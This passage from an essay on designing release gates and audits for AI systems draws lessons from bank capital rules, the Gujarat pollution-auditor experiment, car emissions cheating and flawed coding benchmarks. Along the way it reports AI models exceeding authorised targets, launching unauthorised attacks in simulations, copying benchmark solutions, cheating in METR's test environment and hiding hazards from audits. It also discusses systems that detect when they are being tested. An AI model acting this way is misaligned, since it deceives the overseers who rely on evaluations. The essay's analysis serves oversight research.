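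Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved in one way: it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against staying within bounds, and a score that averaged the two might have hidden the decline. The decision was also commercially awkward. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a new model.

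This is real evidence that a developer will sometimes reject its own product even when doing so hurts the company. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI has a fixed threshold, since Jain described a trade-off and these accounts give no figure. The predecessor may have set a high standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra *more* likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's own simulations, so the perfect result on the first test evidently did not carry over.

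OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new model "critical" for cybersecurity risk and that it was the company's first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. Neither account gives the new model's results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, so these accounts don't show whether the model improved enough to meet the September standard or the standard changed.

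### Overrides, waivers and revisions

Every gate needs exceptions because its designers can't foresee every case. An override sets aside the gate's result for one system. A waiver suspends one condition for one system, and a revision changes the rule for all later systems.

It should be easy for a board to block a system that passed the gate and hard for it to release one that failed. The operator pushes only towards release, so a board that blocks a high-scoring system is seldom giving in to pressure. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 was an override of the first kind, if the model would otherwise have qualified. The record of any override that releases a system should include the approver's name, the reason, and the evidence about the system that the score did not take into account, which cannot be a launch date.

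A waiver needs an expiry date and a substitute for the missing protection. If the hospital's system hasn't completed its security review, the board might let it run for 30 days on computers with no outside connection. When the waiver expires, the board should take the system off the wards unless it meets the original condition. JPMorgan's temporary limit had an expiry date, but the new model arrived the day before and made that date irrelevant. A board should therefore not treat a revision as resolving a breach that is under a waiver.

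A revision is legitimate if it meets four conditions:

1. The reason for it would be just as good if no system were waiting for a decision.
2. The people who approve it do not benefit from a pending promotion, and they have enough time to say no.
3. The review office has applied the old and new rules to the same past systems, published the differences, and reset the threshold to match the new scale.
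4. Systems already under review remain subject to the old rule, or have to pass both.

JPMorgan's change fails at least the third and fourth conditions. If the bank had run both models on the same position and adjusted the limit, the position would have remained in breach. Anthropic's revision does better on openness, and its argument about competitors does not depend on a particular model. The revision fails the second condition because the company that approved it also benefits from being free to continue. An outside body with the power to reject the revision would have made it more credible. Anthropic could also have stated in advance what would release it from the pledge, such as a named rival deploying a comparable model without safeguards, so that outsiders could check whether that had happened.

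Good reasons to revise the threshold include a newly discovered way to game the score, better evidence about what the score predicts, or a change in the harm caused by wrongly releasing or wrongly refusing a system, as estimated by someone other than the operator. A high refusal rate is not enough, because it may mean either that the threshold is too strict or that most of the systems are bad. The board can't easily tell which, because it never sees how the refused systems would have performed. It could find out by admitting a few randomly chosen near misses to a closely supervised trial.

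Evidence of immediate danger justifies tightening the gate at once, even for systems already under review. If an auditor discovers that a test set has leaked, for example, the board should stop using it immediately, although this is unfair to operators who prepared honestly. But if tightening is always quick and loosening always slow, the threshold will rise until the gate keeps out many safe systems and operators start to look for ways around it. Reviewing the threshold on a fixed date each year, when no release decision is pending, gives the board a chance to lower it.

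## Choosing who produces the evidence and who checks it

A well-chosen threshold does no good if false measurements go into the score. The operator knows its system best and also has the strongest reason to flatter it. A designer therefore has to decide who produces the evidence, who selects, pays and can dismiss the checker, and what the checker can see. Four arrangements are common:

| Arrangement | Who gains from a high score | What the checker can see |
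|---|---|---|
| The operator scores itself | The operator, which is also the checker | Everything the operator chose to record |
| The operator hires an auditor | The operator, and an auditor who wants to be hired again | Whatever the contract allows |
| A central body assigns and pays the auditor | The operator, and the auditor only if it takes a bribe | Whatever the gate's rules require |
| A regulator inspects | The operator, and the regulator only if somebody presses it to approve | Whatever the law allows, at the sites it has time to visit |

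Checkers lower in the table generally have less reason to inflate the score, but they also tend to know less about the system. All of them depend on what the operator decided to record much earlier. Srivastava and Sah point out that most organisations deploy AI systems without recording the data needed to answer later questions, such as whether a failure would have happened without the system. If the X-ray team never logged overrides, even the most independent auditor can't review them afterwards. The review office should therefore specify the records before the trial starts and receive its own copies during the trial.

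### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank supervisors have let banks score the risk of their own loans on a large scale. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses. Riskier loans require more capital. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could calculate the risk with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approved, with its own statistical models. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains when its models rate its loans as safe.

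*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) uses German loan records to compare banks' estimates of default risk with actual defaults. Banks moved their loans to the model-based approach in stages, so for some years the same bank had some loans whose estimated risk determined its capital requirement and others whose estimated risk did not. Where the estimates determined capital, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. The banks did not underestimate defaults to a comparable degree on the other loans.

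The banks charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based approach, even though those loans required less capital, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. Honest mistakes seem less likely to explain the results. A model built on data from good years will underestimate defaults in a financial crisis like the one in this period, but that error should have affected both groups of loans. The comparison is still weaker than an experiment, because the banks did not choose at random which loans to move first.

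Supervisors had checked and approved these models, but a supervisor who reads a model can't easily tell a reasonable assumption from a convenient one, particularly when the bank holds most of the data.

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, responded with a limit called the output floor. Once it applies in full, a bank's total risk figure cannot be lower than 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. If the formula gives £100 billion and the bank's models give £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. This bank gains nothing by lowering its estimates further, but a bank whose honest figure is £90 billion can still gain by understating it as £72.5 billion. If the first bank's loans really are as safe as £60 billion implies, the floor also makes it hold capital as if they were riskier, which gives it a reason to replace some of them with riskier loans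 that pay more.

A deployment gate could use the same idea. The review office would calculate its own crude score and let the operator's score exceed it by at most 0.05. If the crude score was 0.82, the operator's score could be no higher than 0.87. This limits how much the operator can gain by exaggerating, but it also holds back a good system whose strengths the crude score misses.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

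Even an outside auditor may profit from a high score. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Gujarat had first relied on a regulator, the state's Pollution Control Board, which inspects factories. But the board is responsible for about 20,000 of them, and in 1996 the High Court concluded that inspections were not enforcing the limits. The court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the board.

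The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports, and plants could lose their water and electricity for not filing an audit.

Plants that reported a payment had spent about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants could look for a lenient auditor, so auditors benefited from a reputation for leniency. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

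Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements at some of these plants. The auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys. The engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, with 73% of them between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' figures.

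As with Colombia's poverty scores, clustering alone doesn't prove that anyone lied. Plants might have reduced their pollution just enough to comply, or the state might have set a limit that most plants could barely meet. Either way, the engineers' figures would have clustered too. Honest measurement error would have pushed some readings above the limit as well as below it. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. This suggests that some auditors wrote down a figure just under the limit because that was cheaper than measuring.

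Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, since the company that issues a security often pays for its rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies rated collateralised debt obligations, which pool many debts and divide the income among investors in order of priority. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams at one agency. The surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the size of the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

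The surveillance team may have had newer information, so this comparison doesn't prove that the other team was biased. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Honest errors would be unlikely to follow that pattern.

### What happened when plants could no longer choose

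Duflo and colleagues then worked with the board to test a different arrangement. The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery assigned 233 of them to a new scheme for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new scheme had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
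- Independent engineers back-checked a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The auditors' reports became much more accurate, though not completely so:

| | Old scheme | New scheme |
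|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely put within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The first row is the difference between the share of auditors' readings that met the limit and the share of engineers' readings that did. False passes and false failures can cancel out, so the true share of wrong readings may be higher.

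Some audit firms worked under both schemes at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, the share of readings that met the limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants in the new scheme. Better firms joining the scheme can't explain this improvement. The firms' higher income can't explain it either, because a firm has the same income whichever plant it is visiting.

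About six months after the last audits, engineers measured pollution in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme. (A standard deviation is a typical distance between one reading and the average.) Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old scheme. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings are real, because the same plants had broken the rules before.

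The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the board's penalties explain why. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where it exceeded the limit more than tenfold. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. A deployment gate would probably have a different effect because it refuses every system below the threshold, so honest measurement should give teams that fall just short a strong reason to improve.

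Roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year. Among those that filed, the fall in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that the dirtiest plants under the old scheme avoided filing. A gate can remove the advantage of not filing by treating a missing audit as a failure.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the new scheme received the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some of them might not work alone. If plants could still choose their auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to invent the readings. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could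 just keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant.

There is tentative evidence that the accuracy payments and the back-checks each improved reporting. Pollution readings in the new scheme jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy payments began. But the payments began for every plant in the scheme at the same time, so another change at the new year may explain the jump. Near the end of the experiment, engineers began to back-check plants in the old scheme, and audit firms that had recently been checked at one of these plants reported more accurately at other old-scheme plants.

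Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade after two years, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, Gujarat's board adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015. The experiment supports that decision, but it can't show whether these two parts would work as well without the central fund and the accuracy payments.

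Pollution is also easier to audit than an AI system. A second engineer can repeat a chimney measurement with the same instrument, but experts may honestly disagree about whether a hospital has an adequate plan for handling errors. Designers can copy the Gujarat scheme most directly for repeatable measurements, such as accuracy on a fixed set of images.

### Which reports to check

A review office can rarely repeat every measurement, so it also needs a rule for choosing which to repeat. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) works out the best rule for an agency that scores people partly on what they report about themselves. The agency gives a benefit to everyone whose score reaches a threshold, and it can audit only a limited number of reports.

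In the terms of a deployment gate, let a promotion be worth 1 to the operator. An operator that the office catches in a lie loses the promotion and pays a fine of c. If the office audits the report with probability q, the average gain from lying is

1 − (1 + c) × q

Lying stops being profitable when q reaches 1 / (1 + c), which is one half if the fine equals the value of the promotion. As with the cosmetic fixes discussed earlier, a larger fine means fewer checks are needed.

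The best rule is to give the same chance of an audit to every operator that passed but might have failed if it had told the truth. The previous section found that gaming is concentrated just above the threshold, but focusing audits there would be less effective, because in this model an operator loses no more by telling a big lie than a small one. If the office checked only scores between 0.90 and 0.92, a dishonest operator would report 0.95.

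The office should always audit a report that cannot be true, and it should not spend audits on operators that could not have passed the threshold by lying. A designer can therefore strengthen the gate without paying for more audits by reducing the number of operators that are able to lie. Suppose 40 systems pass and the office can audit 10 of them. Each has a one in four chance of an audit, so the fine must be three times the value of a promotion to deter lying. If the hospitals' own computers supply the decisive measurements for 20 of the systems, those operators have no opportunity to lie, and the office can use all 10 audits on the other 20. Their chance of an audit rises to one in two, and a fine equal to the promotion's value is enough.

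Gujarat's auditors faced only a 20% chance of a back-check. In this model, deterring lies with so few checks would require a fine of four times what the auditors gained by lying, and the experiment imposed no such fine. But an auditor whose client can't rehire it gains little from a false report unless the client pays a bribe, so random assignment and central payment probably removed much of the need for a large fine.

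The rule generously assumes that audits always expose a lie and that each operator expects all the others to be honest. If gaming spreads and 80 systems pass instead of 40, ten audits cover only one in eight. With a fine of three times the promotion's value, an operator who lies then gains half that value on average. Deterrence therefore weakens as gaming spreads. An office can avoid this by promising to audit a fixed share of the passing systems rather than a fixed number, if it can pay for the extra work.

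The problem is also harder when only a fixed number of systems can be released, because each operator's chances depend on what the others report. Estornell and colleagues show that auditing all the selected operators equally is not always best in this case. It is still the best rule if the designer wants honest reporting to be in each operator's interest whatever the others report.

### Audits that discourage disclosure

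An office could instead audit whatever the operator admits is risky, on the assumption that declared hazards matter most. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a rule can backfire.

The researchers study a language model that answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. To check a rating, they replace or remove that part three times and count how often the answer changes. The model loses points according to the squared difference between its rating and this measurement. With only three trials, even an honest rating will often differ from the measurement by chance, so an audit tends to lower the model's score.

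If the researchers audit each part in proportion to its rating, the model can avoid an audit by rating the part at 0. Zhang and colleagues suggest reserving some audits for parts chosen without regard to the ratings. For a budget of k audits and m parts, the chance of an audit for part j is

α × k/m + (1 − α) × k × (rating of j) / (sum of all ratings)

Here α is the reserved share, or floor. When α is 0, audits follow the ratings, and when α is 1, every part has the same chance of an audit.

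Zhang and colleagues then wrote a program that calculated the highest-scoring ratings in 4,000 cases. When audits followed the ratings, the program rated about 37% of the parts at 0 to avoid losing points. When audits ignored the ratings, its ratings were always truthful. A floor of 10% restored truthful reporting to about 98%. Adding a bonus for each part rated important did not solve the problem, because the program then gave important ratings to parts that had no influence.

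These percentages come from a synthetic model in which a program maximises known payoffs exactly. Five real language models followed the same incentives closely when the researchers gave them a table of the expected payoff for each option, but adapted much less when given only a description of the audit rule. The researchers also assumed that a report with every rating at 0 attracts no audits unless there is a floor, though a human auditor might well find such a report suspicious.

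The result still matters for a gate, because a company's release team can work out how each strategy would score. Suppose the hospital asks the X-ray team to rate ten possible hazards and penalises wrong ratings in the same way. If the ratings determine what gets audited, the team does best by declaring no hazards, because a candid team is audited more and loses more points to chance errors.

A 10% floor may not be enough to prevent this. If the correct rating for all ten hazards is 0.5 and each audit consists of three trials, then under the formula honest ratings beat a report of no hazards only when the floor exceeds 25%. With ten trials per audit, a floor of just over 9% is enough. An office with noisy audits therefore needs either a larger floor or more precise audits.

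Estornell and colleagues also let the report affect the chance of an audit, since only operators that pass are worth auditing. An operator can avoid those audits only by giving up its promotion, but it can avoid an audit of declared hazards by staying silent. A review office should therefore focus its checks on claims that help the operator. It should also check some hazards drawn at random from its own list, including some the operator rated harmless.

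### Who would choose the auditors of AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. At present, a developer that gives outsiders access to confidential information usually negotiates a separate contract with each of them, and can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

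The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all such developers. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements, and examine the company as a whole as well as individual systems. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

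The levels mainly describe what the auditor can see. An auditor could have level 4 access and still depend on the developer for its next contract. Brundage and colleagues address this separately. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they propose standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and audit firms. They call for urgent work on alternative ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but leave open which payment arrangement to use, the question that mattered so much in Gujarat.

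They also propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. In Gujarat, the board could already withdraw auditors' certificates, but auditors filed false reports anyway. Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, but a competent one may still want to please its client. The auditor of auditors would be more useful if it also repeated some of the measurements, because it would then know whose accreditation to revoke. Brundage and colleagues recommend funding independent checks on the quality of audits, which could serve this purpose.

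AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, takes a similar approach to accreditation. It would have the state enrol AI auditors and let the public report misconduct by them. A public list would help outsiders identify the auditors, but it would not by itself stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one.

There are practical reasons to let developers choose their auditors. Few people can audit the most advanced systems, and some of them may work for competitors or lack the security to handle secret information. An auditor also needs time to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. They note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but that this has not kept reporting reliable in the United States. A central body could exclude auditors with conflicts of interest, pick one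 of the rest at random, and appoint it for several years. The developer could object to an auditor for stated reasons but not choose the replacement.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work alongside developers should see much more than auditors who receive a finished file, but they may also come to share the developers' point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about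 three days a year at a plant, far less time than evaluators would spend working inside an AI company.

Later that month, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because the accord is voluntary, a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can stop cooperating without breaking the law. The same is true of the pledges on embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one voluntary commitment, its promise to pause. Either arrangement would be more credible if an outside body appointed the auditors or evaluators for a fixed term that the company could not end early.

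For the hospital's X-ray system, a group of hospitals could run the gate together. Every operator would pay the same fee into a common fund, whether or not its system passed. The group would choose an auditor by lot, and a second team would repeat a random sample of the measurements. The group could pay auditors a bonus for accuracy where a measurement has a right answer, such as the number of tumours the system missed in a fixed set of images. It should not pay them for agreeing with the second team on matters of judgement, because that would give them a reason to guess the second team's judgement instead of reporting their own.

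## Testing systems that are built or trained to pass

An independent auditor can measure a system honestly and still reach the wrong verdict if the system does well on the test and badly elsewhere. Developers improve a product by trying changes and keeping those that raise its score. Training an AI model automates this search and repeats it many thousands of times. Some of the changes it keeps help everywhere, while others help only on that test, and an auditor who uses the same test can't tell them apart by the score.

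Suppose the hospital's X-ray system scores 0.94 on a set of images that its developers know well. The team may have prepared legitimately, by studying the system's mistakes and repairing their causes. It may have fitted the system narrowly to those images, for example by tuning it to the one scanner that produced them. Or the system may detect that someone is testing it and behave differently when it does. These invented results show how the three cases differ:

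| | Known test images | New test images | Ordinary work on the wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate preparation | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Narrow fitting | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Detecting the test | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Testing a system on new images shows whether it was fitted too narrowly to the old ones, but not whether it can tell when it is being tested, because a system that recognises one test may recognise the next one too. That only shows up when its test results are compared with its results in ordinary work, which are harder to interpret. For example, accuracy might be lower on the wards just because the scanners there are older.

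### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

In 2009 the European Union set limits, enforced with penalties, on the average CO2 emissions of new cars. The limits applied to emissions measured in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year and then began to fall by about 3% a year. Carmakers met the 2015 target two years early.

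*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared official CO₂ figures with fuel records from about 1.3 million cars in eight European countries. On average, new cars emitted 8% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. Official emissions fell by 30% over those years, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, but emissions on the road fell by only about 10%.

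Some gap is normal because nobody drives exactly as a car runs in a laboratory, but Tietge and colleagues cite several studies that attribute most of the gap's growth to carmakers optimising for the test and using loopholes in its rules. For example, when independent organisations measured the driving resistance that the rollers should simulate, they got higher values than the carmakers had submitted. The gap also widened sharply when carmakers brought out a new generation of a model, which is when engineers have the most freedom to design for the test.

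The gap also had innocent causes, such as air conditioning, which nearly every new car now has and which stays off in the laboratory. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review, attributes only 10 to 20% of the gap to margins in the certification procedure and stresses driving style and traffic. These factors explain why a gap exists better than they explain why it more than quadrupled, because drivers' habits did not change that much.

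The gap stopped growing between 2015 and 2017, when carmakers had met one target and the next was not due until 2020. Campbell's law would predict this, because the pressure on the measure had eased. But carmakers were also selling fewer diesel cars, which tend to have larger gaps, and may have run out of loopholes.

From 2017 the EU phased in a more realistic laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, calculated that for cars registered in Germany in 2018 the gap was 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one. The gap then began to grow again. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that it rose from 18% in 2021 to 19% in 2023 for cars other than plug-in hybrids, based on readings from the fuel meters that new European cars must now carry. Drivers' own records give a lower figure, 11 to 12%, but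 it is also rising. The Government of the Netherlands' *Real-world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025), based on fuel-card data, reports a growing gap since 2022 for petrol and diesel cars.

The new test gave buyers a more accurate figure, but it did little to make engines cleaner. Between 2018 and 2023, the official emissions of new cars with combustion engines fell by 16%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 1%. Part of the difference comes from plug-in hybrids, whose official figures assume that owners drive on electricity far more than they do. The EU had replaced one fixed, known test with another, so carmakers could start tailoring their cars to the new one.

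### A stronger corner and a switched-off filter

Building a product to pass a narrow test can still improve it. In 2012 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier, and carmakers strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016 the institute repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one performed well enough for the top rating, and one did badly enough for the lowest.

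The drivers of these cars were safer, but the rating did not show how safe the whole car was. The institute began to rate the passenger's side in 2017, and most of the midsize cars in the first round earned the top rating. These were different models, so this is not a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that carmakers could protect the passenger once that protection was rated.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are an example of the third case. According to the official notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the cars' software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when they were being tested. The full emissions controls came on only during the test, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In normal driving, the cars emitted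 up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases. Nearly half a million of the cars were in the United States, according to Yacobucci (2015).

The back-checks that worked in Gujarat would have failed here, because the software would have detected a repeat of the official test and given a second engineer the same clean result. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, regulators found the software after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, raised questions in 2014 about what the cars emitted on the road. The affected models went back to 2009.

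Within days of its notice, the EPA told carmakers that it was adding evaluations designed to find such software (announcement reproduced in The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015). In Europe, an on-road test for nitrogen oxides became compulsory for most new cars in 2019. Speed and steering on a public road don't follow a set pattern, so software has far fewer cues for detecting a test. Roadside sensors in European cities have since recorded far lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars approved under the on-road rules than from earlier models.

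### Benchmarks that models have already seen

AI developers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually scored automatically. OpenAI says benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions, so a flawed benchmark can affect which systems it releases.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source software projects. A model receives a program's code and a description of a fault, and it passes if its repair satisfies tests it can't see. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. In another, the tests checked repairs for three faults when the description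 covered only one.

These flaws affect about 82 of the 500 tasks. If no model could solve those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months.

The probable explanation is contamination, meaning that the test material was in the models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task word for word. This could have happened without anyone intending it, because the projects are public and developers train their models on public code. As with narrow fitting, the score on these tasks rises but becomes a less reliable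 measure of how well the model would do on others.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit that judged 15 to 24% of the cases unsolvable.

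The top score is itself suspicious. A model that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks fails about 144. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, the model passed at least 105 of them. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept an incomplete repair, but the engineers named this as the main problem in only about 69. Unless they judged too harshly, the model passed at least 36 others by guessing unstated requirements, reproducing a memorized answer or finding one somewhere.

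The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports on its blog that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, repeated the test with those records blocked, and one model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The account is second-hand, but that drop would turn a pass into a fail at a gate with an 80% threshold.

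Whether a bad benchmark makes a gate too lenient depends on what the score measures. If a high score counts in favour of release, contamination lets weak systems through. But a high score counts against release when the benchmark measures a dangerous ability, so tests that reject correct work make the system look safer than it is. An operator who wants to release the system then benefits from those faults and has no reason to report them.

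Switching to a newer benchmark gives limited protection. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to separate the models reliably. This was true of 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old. They also cite a study that found that only 16% of 445 articles about benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a board sets its threshold where the top models differ by half a point, it may be choosing between them by chance.

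Developers can also choose which results the public sees. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's organisers disputed parts of the paper's analysis. Choosing the best of 27 versions inflates the score in the same way as having ten versions audited and submitting the best, but by more. If the 27 versions are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the top score is about two standard deviations too high on average.

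### When the system changes its own score

Unlike a car in an emissions test, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer can sometimes interfere with the test it is taking. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The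 result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails three without cheating and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheated tasks are dropped and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are beyond its time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. Discarding cheated attempts also biases the result if the model cheats mostly on hard tasks, since the remaining tasks are easier.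 METR found that discarding cheated attempts left no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a board that wants to know whether a model will do its work properly. But the rule is lenient when the board wants to know whether a model is dangerously capable, because cheating makes the model appear less able even if it could have solved the task honestly.

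METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's own test could not settle the question, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion is reasonable, but OpenAI, the company under review, supplied those scores. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, partly because OpenAI had the right to approve the text.

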